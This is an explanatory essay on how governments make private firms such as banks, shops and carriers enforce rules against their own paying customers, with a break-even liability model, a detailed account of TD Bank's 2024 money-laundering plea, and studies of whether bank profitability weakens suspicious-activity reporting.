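# Private firms as enforcers against their own paying customers

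## How governments make private firms enforce rules against their own customers

A shop that sells cigarettes must refuse buyers below the legal age, and it loses a sale each time it does. Officials aren't there to watch each sale, so US states send young people into shops to try to buy tobacco, under the federal Synar program. *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success*, a page from the federal agency for substance abuse and mental health (SAMHSA), reports that the national violation rate fell from 40.1% in the financial year 1997 to 8.5% in 2011, and was 9.6% in 2018. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the West Virginia Bureau for Behavioral Health counted 145 sales in 1,911 undercover attempts, or 7.6%.

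Many larger companies work under the same arrangement. To stop misconduct such as money laundering or smuggling, a government requires or presses a private company to detect, report or refuse the people responsible. Such a company is a deputized firm. The regulated customer is the buyer who pays the firm and whose conduct the rule aims to control. A revenue conflict exists when the firm, or someone inside it, loses money by enforcing the rule properly. Banks, parcel carriers, shipping insurers and chip makers all have such duties, and governments are now asking something similar of the companies that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) and the laboratories that sell access to AI models.

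### Why governments do it

Legal scholars use the term "gatekeeper" for a party that can stop misconduct by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. In the classic treatment, *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should punish people who could have prevented a wrong but neither committed it nor chiefly benefited from it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company.

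Governments usually punish firms for failing to enforce rules against their customers because this costs less than catching the customers directly. A state with a small enforcement budget could in theory catch few wrongdoers and punish them very heavily. Huang's University of Chicago dissertation on the economics of precautions explains that this approach has limits because some wrongdoers cannot pay a larger fine and prison is expensive. The state then has to catch more people, which is slow work for an agency but often cheap for a firm that already holds the customer's name, address and payment record. The firm is also easier to punish because it has assets, a known address and often a licence it could lose. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) describes a related saving in copyright law, where a rights holder can sue one manufacturer of a decoder box instead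 of every person who uses it to copy.

One likely attraction for governments is that a large firm can have more compliance staff than its regulator has examiners. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, reports that Goldman Sachs had about 950 compliance staff in 2016, more than three times as many as in 2004. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, had 416 people to examine Goldman Sachs, Citibank and many other large banks.

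### Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman did not think the arrangement would work everywhere. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out the four conditions on which he thought it depended:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever other suppliers they could turn to.
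- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent third parties, since checks add friction to a firm's dealings with everybody.

Governments step in where firms have too little reason to act, yet they then depend on those same firms to act reliably. Lefouili and Madio show how this problem arises in an online marketplace. Dangerous fakes drive buyers away, so a marketplace that wants repeat business has its own reason to remove them. But many buyers want fake branded shoes, and the loss falls on a brand owner who may not use the marketplace at all. A marketplace that earns most of its revenue from sellers of such fakes loses money by expelling them.

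Reliability also depends on other firms, because refused customers may move to a provider that does not enforce the rule, an effect called displacement. Huang adds that a bank may choose checks that wrongdoers can see, because visible checks send them to other banks. This protects the bank but does little for the public. Employers are a discouraging precedent, since they can ask workers for papers, but any worker they turn away is one they wanted to hire. *Private monitoring of gatekeepers*, an article on immigration law, calls the effort to enlist employers a "chronic failure".

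### Van Loo's enforcer-firm

Van Loo focuses on a newer kind of gatekeeper, which he calls the enforcer-firm. This is a large company at the centre of the economy that a regulator orders to police other businesses. US agencies have required Facebook to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards, BP to audit offshore oil platform operators, and American Express to oversee debt collectors and call centres. The enforcer-firm writes inspection rights into its contracts and puts pressure on violators, ending the relationship as a last resort.

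An enforcer's independence depends heavily on who pays whom. An auditor who refuses to approve a client's report may lose the client. An enforcer-firm is usually the client itself, or controls something the other business badly needs, so it can threaten to leave without risking its own income. Van Loo concludes that enforcer-firms should be harder to capture than the old gatekeepers. That conclusion does not apply to a bank screening its depositors or a carrier screening its shippers, because the parties they screen pay them. A bank can even be in both positions, since it pays its call centres and also earns fees from the companies whose shares it underwrites.

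Even a firm with leverage over the business it oversees may only pretend to enforce the rules. In one lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission found emails in which a health care company reprimanded a telemarketer for misconduct. The company's representative then assured the telemarketer that the point was to protect himself "so nobody can say that I never told them lol".

Van Loo's larger worry is unaccountable power. A company that decides whom to cut off does much of a regulator's work, but it is not bound by the statutes that make US agencies follow fair procedures and open their records, and courts have rarely treated such companies as part of the state. A large firm might also write its rules to hold back smaller rivals. Few people switch banks or social networks, and outsiders seldom see how well a firm enforces its rules, so Van Loo relies mostly on agencies, rather than on customers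 leaving, to check the enforcers. For example, examiners from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau faulted credit reporting agencies for poor monitoring of the companies that supplied their data, and found improvement two years later. When Van Loo wrote, it was still unclear whether enforcer-firms work well overall. He had evidence that more frequent public inspections cut factory pollution by about 3%, but no comparable study of large private firms as enforcers.

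### Duties and standards of liability

Laws usually require a deputized firm to do some mix of the following: identify its customers, monitor what they do afterwards, report suspicions to the authorities, and refuse or drop customers whom the rule forbids it to serve. Firms identify customers through know-your-customer checks, which verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the product for. US banks report suspicions to the Treasury in confidential suspicious activity reports.

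These duties put different amounts of revenue at risk. A firm that refuses a customer loses that customer's payments at once, while a firm that reports a suspicion may keep the account, at least for a while. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal that builds on this by requiring gatekeepers to report early and giving immunity to those who report and continue to act in good faith. An early duty applies before the firm's bond with the client grows strong, and a low threshold for reporting makes it harder for the firm to escape the duty by ignoring warning signs.

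Public enforcement policy also affects the two duties differently. Huang imagines a state that punishes wrongdoers more severely but catches fewer of them, leaving overall deterrence unchanged. A gatekeeper with a duty to refuse then has less reason to make an effort, because its own lapses are discovered less often. The effect on a gatekeeper with a duty to report is ambiguous, because its lapses are also less visible but each report deters wrongdoers more.

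A firm's exposure to penalties depends heavily on what the authorities must prove after a breach. Under strict liability, the firm is liable whether or not it knew of the breach. A US appeals court upheld this standard in a case involving the parcel carrier FedEx. Under a knowledge standard, the authorities must show that the firm knew what the customer was doing or, in some versions, had reason to know. Courts commonly treat wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding facts that would confirm a suspicion, as a form of knowledge. Under other rules, the test is whether the firm ran an adequate compliance programme, with suitable checks, staff and records. Some rules add a safe harbour, which protects a firm from penalty if it followed a set procedure.

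Huang compares three companies that faced accusations over terrorism. In 2023, the US Supreme Court rejected a claim against Google over YouTube videos. Lafarge, a French cement maker, pleaded guilty to conspiring to support terrorist organisations and paid $780 million. The bank HSBC paid $85 million for failures in its compliance programme, which had inadequate monitoring and poor risk assessment.

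A standard based on knowledge is hard to apply to a company, because one employee may have the invoice and another the warning. *Catching the corporate conscience*, by Bant, proposes inferring a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. A programme standard requires somebody to define reasonable care, which Lefouili and Madio note can be difficult from case to case. It also rewards the appearance of care. Eckstein and Shapira found in 2024 that the outside compliance advisers companies rely on to win lenient treatment are rarely held accountable for compliance failures.

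### A break-even model

A little arithmetic shows when a revenue conflict should matter. Let *m* be the profit a firm expects from a doubtful customer, *p* the chance that the authorities catch and punish the firm for keeping that customer, and *F* the penalty, including lawsuits and lost business. A firm that cares only about money gains from keeping the customer when

*m* > *p* × *F*.

If, to use invented figures, the profit *m* is $200,000 and the penalty *F* is $10 million, the break-even chance of being caught is *m*/*F*, or 2%. At a 1% chance, the expected penalty is $100,000, so the firm keeps the customer. At 3%, it is $300,000, and the firm does better to refuse. Even a penalty fifty times the profit doesn't deter a firm that expects the authorities to catch fewer than one case in fifty. The firm's calculation doesn't include the harm to the public.

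Now let the firm screen before it decides. Suppose that one doubtful customer in five is breaking the law, and that the authorities catch 15% of the firms that serve a lawbreaker. An unexamined customer then carries a 3% chance of penalty. Suppose too that a check costs $20,000 and always gives the right answer. The expected result per customer depends on the liability standard:

| What the firm does | Strict liability | Knowledge standard |
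|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone without looking | −$100,000 | +$200,000 |
| Screens and refuses the lawbreakers | +$140,000 | +$140,000 |
| Refuses everyone | $0 | $0 |

Under strict liability, screening is the firm's best choice. The firm earns $200,000 from each of four customers in five, an average of $160,000 per customer screened, and pays $20,000 for each check. Under a knowledge standard, the firm faces no penalty for lawbreaking it doesn't know about, so screening leaves it $60,000 worse off per customer. The check accounts for $20,000 of that. The other $40,000 is lost profit on lawbreakers, so screening would lose money even if the check were free. The firm would have to give up those customers once it knew about them, because a 15% chance of a $10 million penalty far outweighs $200,000 in profit.

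Courts can correct this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, if they apply it often enough. If they apply it in a share *w* of the cases that the authorities uncover, not looking earns $200,000 minus *w* × $300,000, and screening becomes the better choice once *w* passes 20%. An adequate-programme standard fails in another way. If a $5,000 programme satisfies the inspectors but finds nobody, the firm complies and still earns $195,000.

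In the 1990s, American courts came close to rewarding online services for not knowing what their customers posted. Zittrain recounts two defamation suits over subscribers' posts. In 1991 a court excused CompuServe because it wrongly believed the company couldn't screen uploads in advance. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher, which exposed it to much greater liability, because Prodigy presented itself as a family service and did screen. The judge acknowledged that Prodigy might prefer to become more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling in 1996 with a law that included a "Good Samaritan" clause protecting services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Lefouili and Madio report criticism that the European Union's e-Commerce Directive lacks such a clause and so discourages platforms from monitoring. Cunningham similarly argues that the threat of liability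 can make financial gatekeepers less willing to look for fraud.

### Who inside the firm gains

The model treats a firm as one person, but in a real company the gains and losses fall on different people. Suppose a salesperson earns a $10,000 commission on the doubtful customer and would lose a job worth $150,000 if the authorities caught the firm. At a 3% chance of being caught, the salesperson's expected loss is $4,500, which leaves an expected gain of $5,500 on a customer who costs the owners an expected $100,000. Owners' interests differ too, because a shareholder who sells before the penalty arrives keeps the profit and avoids the fine.

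Compliance staff earn no commission, and they have little to show for their work when they prevent a crime. Their budgets and promotions often depend on managers whose own results depend on sales. *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, a later article by Van Loo, observes that whistleblower protections are strongest for employees who help shareholders, for instance by reporting embezzlement. An employee who wants to turn away a profitable customer for the public's sake has weaker protection.

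### Two kinds of error

Compliance quality means both how often a firm stops customers it should stop and how rarely it refuses lawful ones, so counting refusals alone is a poor test. If 100 of a firm's 10,000 customers are breaking the law, and its check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, the firm stops 90 lawbreakers, misses 10, and turns away 495 innocent people.

Severe liability encourages over-compliance, in which firms refuse or report lawful customers to avoid the risk of a penalty. If the firm in the table had no workable check, strict liability would lead it to refuse everyone, turning away four lawful customers for each lawbreaker. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models banks that face excessive fines for missing money laundering. In the model, these banks report transactions that are less suspicious, and the extra reports make it harder for the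 authorities to pick out the serious ones.

The danger is not inevitable. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially when the authorities then took action, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This result and Takáts's can both be right, because Takáts was writing about excessive fines and Gara and colleagues about inspections.

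### Other reasons enforcement fails

A firm that the government requires to police its customers may let wrongdoers through for reasons other than putting revenue first. A customer may deceive it with forged papers or a front company. The firm may be unable to see what it is handling, as when a carrier ships a sealed box. Or it may have too few people and too little money for the job. These problems need different remedies, and a heavier fine does little for a firm that checked honestly but was fooled by a good forgery.

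Studies of shops suggest how to distinguish between the explanations. In the Netherlands, *Why should i comply?* found that alcohol sellers obeyed the age limit in only 18.5% of 146 test visits. In 96 of those visits, the seller did nothing to establish the buyer's age. Deception cannot explain this failure to check, and neither can poor visibility, because the buyer was standing at the counter. Greed could explain it, but so could other reasons. Some cafeteria staff told the researchers that young customers rarely came in, or that they knew their customers' ages.

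In another experiment, a municipality drew shops' attention to the rule without changing their profit on cigarettes. It gave them information, sent in test buyers who looked under age, and told the shops how they had done. *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers* reports that refusals rose from 70.4% to 95.8%, compared with a rise from 80.0% to 85.2% in a comparison group. Habit and inattention probably explain part of the shops' earlier failure to refuse these buyers, although the visits may also have made shopkeepers think a penalty was more likely. A warning by itself may achieve little. In Lithuania in 2022, close to 45% of underage test buyers were able to buy alcohol, and telling store chains about the test beforehand made no significant difference, according to *A mystery-shopping study to test enforcement of minimum legal purchasing age*.

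Lack of resources is the hardest explanation to separate from the revenue conflict, because a firm sets its own compliance budget. A small shop may have nobody to spare, but a large, profitable company that understaffs its compliance department has chosen to do so, and may well have done it because better checks would reduce revenue. Budget records and internal messages can help distinguish the two explanations, particularly where they show that employees had identified a customer as a problem, had the power to refuse the business, and kept the account for the money.

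## TD Bank: a compliance budget held flat while risks grew

The US prosecution of TD Bank made many budget records and internal messages of this kind public. TD Bank is the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank and the tenth-largest bank in the United States, with more than 1,100 branches and over 10 million customers. In October 2024 it became the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, describes nearly ten years in which managers held down spending on anti-money-laundering work while the business grew. Prosecutors had good reason to pick the most damaging messages, but the bank has agreed not to contradict the statement.

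### What US law asks of a bank

The Bank Secrecy Act requires every bank to run a working anti-money-laundering programme with written policies and controls, a named officer in charge, staff training, independent testing, and continuing checks on who the customers are and what they do. The programme must also fit the bank's own risks, so the bank has to adjust it when it launches a new product or takes on riskier customers. A bank of TD's size can't check its transactions by hand, so it needs software that compares them with a set of rules, known as scenarios, and raises an alert when one matches. Analysts then read each alert and decide whether to take it further.

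Banks must also send reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. They must file a currency transaction report within 15 days of any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious. The report must name both the person who carried out the transaction and the account holder.

Deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report takes judgement. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the Treasury's case against TD, explains that a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts. Filing doesn't oblige it to close the account, and FinCEN encourages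 banks to consider closer monitoring or restrictions as alternatives.

A bank's duty to report applies once it has reason to suspect, so it can't rely on simple ignorance. To impose a civil penalty, FinCEN must show that the bank acted wilfully, which it can do by proving reckless disregard or wilful blindness.

### The flat cost paradigm

TD's managers called their budgeting rule the "flat cost paradigm". Every department, including the one that looked for money laundering, had to keep its budget level from year to year even as revenue rose. The pressure to follow the rule came from senior executives, and the group's chief anti-money-laundering officer and the head of the US programme applied it. Both listed this among their achievements in their self-assessments. The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in the financial year 2021 than in 2018, although its profits rose by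 about 26% over that period. In 2019 the chief anti-money-laundering officer emailed the executive responsible for the budget about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the US budget stayed roughly the same.

The effects soon showed in TD's backlog, which FinCEN put at more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018. When a senior executive called the situation "really concerning" the next year, the chief officer responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". FinCEN concluded that TD had knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less" than its peers.

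### What the bank did not monitor

The U.S. Department of Justice says that from at least 2014 until late 2022, TD added no new scenarios to its monitoring software and removed at least nine. FinCEN mentions a dozen scenarios that the bank introduced between 2013 and 2015, so the freeze may have begun a little later than the department says. Between 2017 and 2021, staff proposed six new scenarios, and managers implemented none of them.

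The software also did not screen transfers between accounts at TD, most cheques, or any domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries wages and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank failed to monitor 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value, or 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. Most of this money was probably innocent, so the total does not measure how much criminals moved. Staff had proposed monitoring ACH payments in 2012, but an executive rejected the idea.

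Some of TD's monitoring had almost no practical effect. TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017, and in 2020 added it to two monitoring scenarios built for wire transfers. These raised an alert when a personal account received more than $10,000, or sent more than $9,000, within five days. But customers could move only $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so ordinary use would almost never trigger an alert. In 2021 managers told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's federal supervisor, that they were monitoring Zelle. Later that year, managers described new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

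Every alert takes an analyst's time, and managers often judged changes by how many alerts they would produce. When staff wanted to update an old list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase false alarms. In 2019 a committee of executives learned that the bank had never given 1.6 million customers a risk rating, and that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. Members recommended against any special effort to fix this and discussed keeping their message to regulators consistent.

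### Warnings and jokes

In 2013 FinCEN and the OCC fined TD $37.5 million for failing to promptly report about $900 million of suspicious activity in a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. Two years later the OCC told the bank to monitor its high-risk customers more closely. Managers suspended work on this in 2016 for lack of resources and again in 2017, partly because of cost, but they told OCC examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the new monitoring scenarios were in development. Internal auditors and three outside consultants also found faults in the monitoring. The boards of directors heard about the audit findings, but FinCEN found no evidence that anyone told them about many of the specific gaps until late in the period.

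Lower-level employees knew how weak the controls were. In October 2021 a technologist asked a colleague what "the bad guys" thought of the bank's defences, and the colleague replied "Easy target". An employee explained the bank's failure to stop one laundering method by writing "we r the most convenient bank lol", a reference to TD's advertising slogan, "America's Most Convenient Bank".

### The three laundering networks

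Da Ying Sze's network, the largest, moved about $474 million through TD between January 2018 and February 2021. Sze deposited cash, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, into accounts in other people's names, then quickly sent the money out by wire transfer or official bank cheque. He tried several banks and found TD the most permissive. He gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep them processing his transactions.

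Staff could see that Sze was laundering money. In July 2020 a security camera recorded him handling a $372,000 cash transaction at a Manhattan branch while the account's nominal owner sat in the background. When one employee asked how another day's activity was "not money laundering", a back-office colleague answered "oh it 100% is". Yet the bank filed 564 currency transaction reports, covering about $413 million, that did not name Sze as the person carrying out the transactions.

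Branches sent internal warnings about the network, but the team that received them was understaffed and told several branches to stop reporting customers it already knew about. Some branch employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity. The head of the US programme received regular reports in 2020 that picked out the network's unusual purchases. She told investigators that she hadn't read them carefully because she thought other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient.

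The second network claimed to trade in jewellery, gold and diamonds. It moved about $123 million through at least five shell companies between March 2021 and March 2023. In 2011 the bank had switched off a monitoring scenario that flagged large cash deposits by businesses, supposedly for a short time, but left it off until late 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the scenario would have raised about 161 alerts on the network's main account. TD filed no suspicious activity report on the group until law enforcement contacted the bank in April 2022, when the network had already moved nearly $120 million.

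The third network put money into US accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. It moved more than $39 million between November 2019 and November 2022. It obtained up to 46 debit cards for a single account, although the bank's limit was 15. Five employees took bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account to help launderers who used this method. One opened an account while the branch was closed. TD identified the five only after police arrested the first in October 2023.

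The bank had recognised the Colombian pattern in April 2019, when its own analysts recommended looking for corrupt insiders. That September, managers acknowledged that other banks had tightened their rules and that the launderers were moving to TD. They discussed stricter rules for opening accounts but dropped the idea because of the effect on "customer experience" and the extra staff required. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

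The sums for the three networks add up to about $636 million, slightly less than the $671 million that the bank admitted in total.

TD was slow to close accounts even after it had decided to drop a customer. For much of the period, one employee handled thousands of closure requests a year, and closing an account took nearly four months on average. Between 2018 and 2021, customers the bank had already decided to drop made another $5.16 billion of transactions. The authorities don't always want accounts closed quickly, though. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), prosecutors complain that TD refused their requests to keep certain accounts open during the investigation.

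### The penalties

TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, maintain an inadequate compliance programme and file false cash reports. Its US holding company pleaded guilty to the programme and reporting failures. After the authorities credited some of one another's penalties, the total came to about $3.1 billion.

| Authority | Penalty | Payable after credits |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $1,886.9 million | $1,763.4 million |
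| FinCEN | $1,300.0 million | $757.0 million |
| OCC | $450.0 million | $450.0 million |
| Federal Reserve | $123.5 million | $123.5 million |
| Total | | $3,093.9 million |

Most of the Justice Department's share came from a provision that allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day without an adequate programme. According to the holding company's plea agreement, in Toronto-Dominion Bank's *6-K Current report (foreign)*, prosecutors applied the maximum to every day from 1 January 2014 to 30 October 2023, for a total of $1.795 billion. They added the $723,098 the bank had gained from the offence, then took off 20% for partial cooperation and about $2 million for bonuses the bank had recovered or withheld. TD missed a larger discount partly because it had not told prosecutors about the gap in its monitoring. The ordinary sentencing guidelines would have produced a fine of $300 million to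 $600 million.

The OCC also limited the bank's growth by barring its total assets from exceeding their 30 September 2024 level while the order lasts, and prolonged failure to comply can lower that limit (OCC, 2024). The board must also certify certain matters before the bank pays a dividend. The plea agreements provide for five years' probation and an independent monitor for three years, and FinCEN required a monitor as well.

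### How far this was a revenue conflict

There is little sign that TD kept its controls weak to earn fees from launderers. TD's agreed gain of $723,098 is about 11 cents for every $100 that the networks moved. Launderers seem to have liked TD for its low fees. Sze used personal accounts for business because they carried lower fees, and the Colombian network paid less for foreign withdrawals than it would have at other banks.

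In the clearest exception, employees saw a particular suspicious customer's business as valuable. According to FinCEN, whose account appears to describe the jewellery network, TD's sales team wrote that "the cash is what is making this [relationship] so lucrative", and the bank waived fees as a gesture of goodwill. Branch staff were already worried about the deposits, and another bank had closed the group's accounts after less than a month.

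Stricter rules on opening accounts and issuing cards would have worsened the "customer experience" for many law-abiding people, and TD competed on convenience. Proper enforcement might therefore have cost the bank revenue from these customers, and confiscating the fees that launderers paid would do little to change that.

Saving money explains more of the record than either kind of revenue. The bank could afford a larger compliance budget, and its managers knew the existing one was too small, but they rewarded one another for not increasing it. So they kept the budget small for profit, and they would have had the same reason to do so even if the bank had earned nothing from suspicious customers.

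Other explanations account for only part of the failure. The networks used shell companies and false account holders, but branch staff saw through Sze's arrangement. Bribery explains what some branch employees did, but not why the software left most transactions unmonitored. TD blamed old technology, and an upgrade it expected to finish in October 2017 did run into trouble and wasn't completed until December 2019. But FinCEN attributed the delays largely to underinvestment, and noted that the bank had rejected a request for more computer memory because of the cost.

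### What the penalty does to the break-even calculation

TD's net income was about $2.3 billion in 2023, so the $3.1 billion in total penalties equals about 16 months of profit at that rate. The penalties are roughly 14% of the $22.6 billion that TD would have earned at the same rate over the whole period of the offence, though this comparison is rough because profits varied from year to year. The maximum daily fine of $500,000 is about 8% of the $6.3 million that the bank earned on an average day in 2023.

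In the break-even model, a bank that underspends on monitoring gains mainly the money it saves. Spread over the period of the offence, the $3.1 billion penalty comes to about $315 million a year. A bank certain of paying that much would gain from underspending only if it saved more than $315 million a year. If it put the chance of paying at one in ten, it would gain by saving more than about $31 million a year, or 1.4% of TD's 2023 profit. The true threshold is probably lower, because the bank gets the savings years before it pays the penalty.

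TD's managers had reason to expect a much smaller penalty. The bank's 2013 fine was $37.5 million, or less than $4 million a year over the same period. Prosecutors had never sought the maximum daily fine against any financial institution, according to *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank’s Guilty Plea*. Monaco told bank boards that the business case for compliance should now be clear. It is clearer, but only for banks that expect prosecutors to find their failures and repeat the penalty. At TD, auditors and examiners had recorded parts of the problem for years before the bank was penalized for it.

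The asset cap may do more than a fine to change a bank's behaviour once the authorities have caught it. A bank can pay a fine and return to its old budget, but the cap limits its business until it satisfies the OCC, so it has to enforce the rules properly to earn more revenue. The cap does less to deter a bank that doubts it will be caught.

The penalties also fell mostly on shareholders. *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks* reports that TD took back bonuses from its chief executive and others, which reduced the fine by about $2 million. That is small beside the $3.1 billion, but recovering pay does affect the people who decided how much to spend on compliance.

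### Repairs and supervision after the plea

TD had begun fixing its controls before it pleaded guilty. It replaced the head of the US programme and nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024. In August 2024 it began introducing new monitoring software, with further stages planned for 2025. When FinCEN issued its order that October, the bank had still not fully closed the gap in its monitoring of ACH payments and cheques. It agreed to have a consultant search old transactions for suspicious activity that the bank should have reported. FinCEN also ordered, for the first time, an independent review of the part individual employees had played.

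The monitor's three-year term starts when the bank hires the monitor, so it should last until at least October 2027. Probation should last until at least October 2029. Prosecutors can extend the monitor's term or end it early, and the court can shorten the probation. The court can require the bank to keep a monitor, but the plea agreement lets prosecutors decide whether the bank is following the monitor's recommendations. The pressure on TD to keep spending therefore depends partly on how strict prosecutors choose to be.

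## Studies of many banks: does the need for profit weaken screening?

TD Bank failed badly enough to face prosecution, so its record can't show whether banks in general screen less carefully when they need money. Two studies of many banks seem to disagree. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues argue in *Dirty Money*, a working paper dated January 2022, that US banks under pressure to earn more become laxer about reporting customers and so attract criminals. Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe an experiment in *Banking bad?*, an article in the *American Journal of Political Science*. Banks around the world paid little attention to how risky a new customer looked, and no measurable attention to how much money it might bring.

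### How laxity could produce more reports

The federal examination manual calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report "an inherently subjective judgment", and branch staff who deal with the customer provide much of the information behind it. Gao and colleagues built a model of a bank that uses this discretion to maximise its profit.

The bank in the model has ordinary customers, whom it knows to be honest, and risky customers, some of whom launder money. Its monitoring sometimes reveals whether a risky customer is laundering money. A lax bank reports only the customers it has found to be criminals, while a strict bank also reports the risky customers it couldn't classify. Criminals learn from one another, or from the questions that staff ask, which banks are lax, and take their money to those banks.

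Laxity therefore pushes the number of reports in opposite directions. The bank reports a smaller share of its risky customers, which Gao and colleagues call the strategic reporting effect. But it also has more risky customers to report, which they call the strategic advertising effect. Some invented figures show how the two can cancel out. Suppose that one risky customer in five is a launderer, that monitoring gives an answer half the time, and that the lax bank attracts six times as many risky customers:

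| | Strict bank | Lax bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risky customers | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Launderers among them | 200 | 1,200 |
| Reports filed | 600 | 600 |
| Innocent customers reported | 400 | 0 |
| Launderers not reported | 0 | 600 |

These banks would seem equally careful to anyone who only counted their reports. If the lax bank attracted even more risky customers, it would file more reports than the strict one and seem more careful.

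Less profitable banks have more reason to be lax about screening because a fine can't take more from a bank than it has. Suppose a bank would earn $1 million from risky customers if it were strict and $6 million if it were lax, but laxity carries a 10% chance of a fine that wipes the bank out. A bank with $60 million of profit from ordinary business expects $61 million if it is strict and $59.4 million if it is lax, so it chooses to be strict. A bank with only $20 million of ordinary profit has less to lose. It expects $21 million if it is strict and $23.4 million if it is lax, so it takes the risk. Gao and colleagues add that a bank needn't be close to failure to have this incentive. Managers who earn a bonus for reaching a profit target can have similar reasons to take the risk.

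### Evidence from US counties

FinCEN publishes the number of reports from each county but not which banks filed them, so Gao and colleagues compared counties, using bank data from 2013 to 2018. They estimated the financial health of each county's banks by averaging figures for the parent companies, giving more weight to banks with more local deposits. They then checked whether a county's reports rose or fell, relative to other counties in the same state, as its banks' financial health changed. The average county had about 1.4 reports of suspected money laundering per 1,000 residents a year.

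Counties where a few banks held most of the deposits, and so faced less competition, had fewer reports. An increase of one standard deviation in this concentration, roughly a typical difference between counties, was associated with about 11% to 16% fewer reports. A similar increase in either banks' equity (the owners' money that absorbs losses) or what banks earned from lending after paying their depositors was associated with about 4% fewer. For return on assets, the broadest measure of profit, the difference was only 1.7%, so the evidence on competition is stronger than the evidence on profit.

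Gao and colleagues conclude that banks under pressure are laxer, and that they attract enough criminals to file more reports overall, despite the reports they fail to file. The same pattern could appear without any laxity if weak banks and launderers happened to be in the same places. To check, the researchers used reports from casinos and money-transfer businesses as a measure of local crime. Their conclusions held after they controlled for these reports, which had no significant link with the state of local banks. The connection between low profits and bank reports also tended to be stronger in areas that the government designates as centres of drug trafficking or financial crime, where a lax bank could attract more criminals.

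The researchers also tried to estimate how strict each bank was and how many criminals used it, neither of which can be observed directly. By their estimate, a fall in return on assets of 0.1 percentage points, about the gap between banks in the upper and lower parts of the range, made a bank about 12% less likely to report a suspicious transaction. It also brought in extra risky customers equal to 0.24% of the bank's clients. The laxest banks had about 30% more criminal customers than the strictest. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about how criminals choose a bank.

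### A windfall from shale gas

A link between bank profits and reports doesn't prove that one causes the other, so Gao and colleagues used a change in banks' finances that had nothing to do with local crime. During the boom in shale oil and gas, landowners and workers in the producing areas put their new money in local banks, which could then use it at their branches elsewhere. The researchers identified banks with branches in nine producing states, including Texas, Pennsylvania and North Dakota, and then studied counties outside those states where the same banks also operated.

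In those distant counties, reports fell as the banks' shale windfall grew. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the boom was associated with roughly 4% to 10% fewer reports, depending on the measure used. The result held after the researchers controlled for growth in lending, employment and the number of local businesses.

This is good evidence that a bank's finances affect how many reports it files, but weaker evidence that they affect how strict it is. A bank with plenty of new deposits from Texas has less need to look for depositors in Ohio's neighbours, and may open fewer accounts there. With fewer new customers, it would have fewer suspicious ones to report, even if its staff applied the same standards. Strong competition for deposits could likewise increase the number of reports by making people switch banks more often.

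### Could the extra reports be defensive?

Struggling banks might also file more reports because they fear a fine and so report anything that might matter. If so, Gao and colleagues reason, banks that file many reports should have no more trouble with regulators than others, and perhaps less. They tested this with a database of corporate violations and found instead that counties with more reports later had a larger share of their deposits in banks with money-laundering violations.

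The connection is small, however. One extra report per 1,000 residents, a large increase for the average county, went with a rise of only about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points in that share. An investigation could also produce this pattern by itself, because a bank that knows regulators are looking at it has good reason to file more reports before any penalty arrives. Defensive reports and violations would then rise together, so the test can't rule out defensive filing. Gara and colleagues found a similar response in Italy, where banks filed more reports after inspections. The estimate of each bank's hidden strictness can't rule out defensive filing either, because it uses the same records of violations.

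Gao and colleagues also considered whether unprofitable banks file many poor reports because they can't afford good monitoring. They found that the link between profit and reports was much stronger for the ten largest banks, which could most easily pay for better systems, and no stronger than average for small ones. This is evidence against a lack of money as the explanation, but large banks could still be choosing to spend too little, as TD did.

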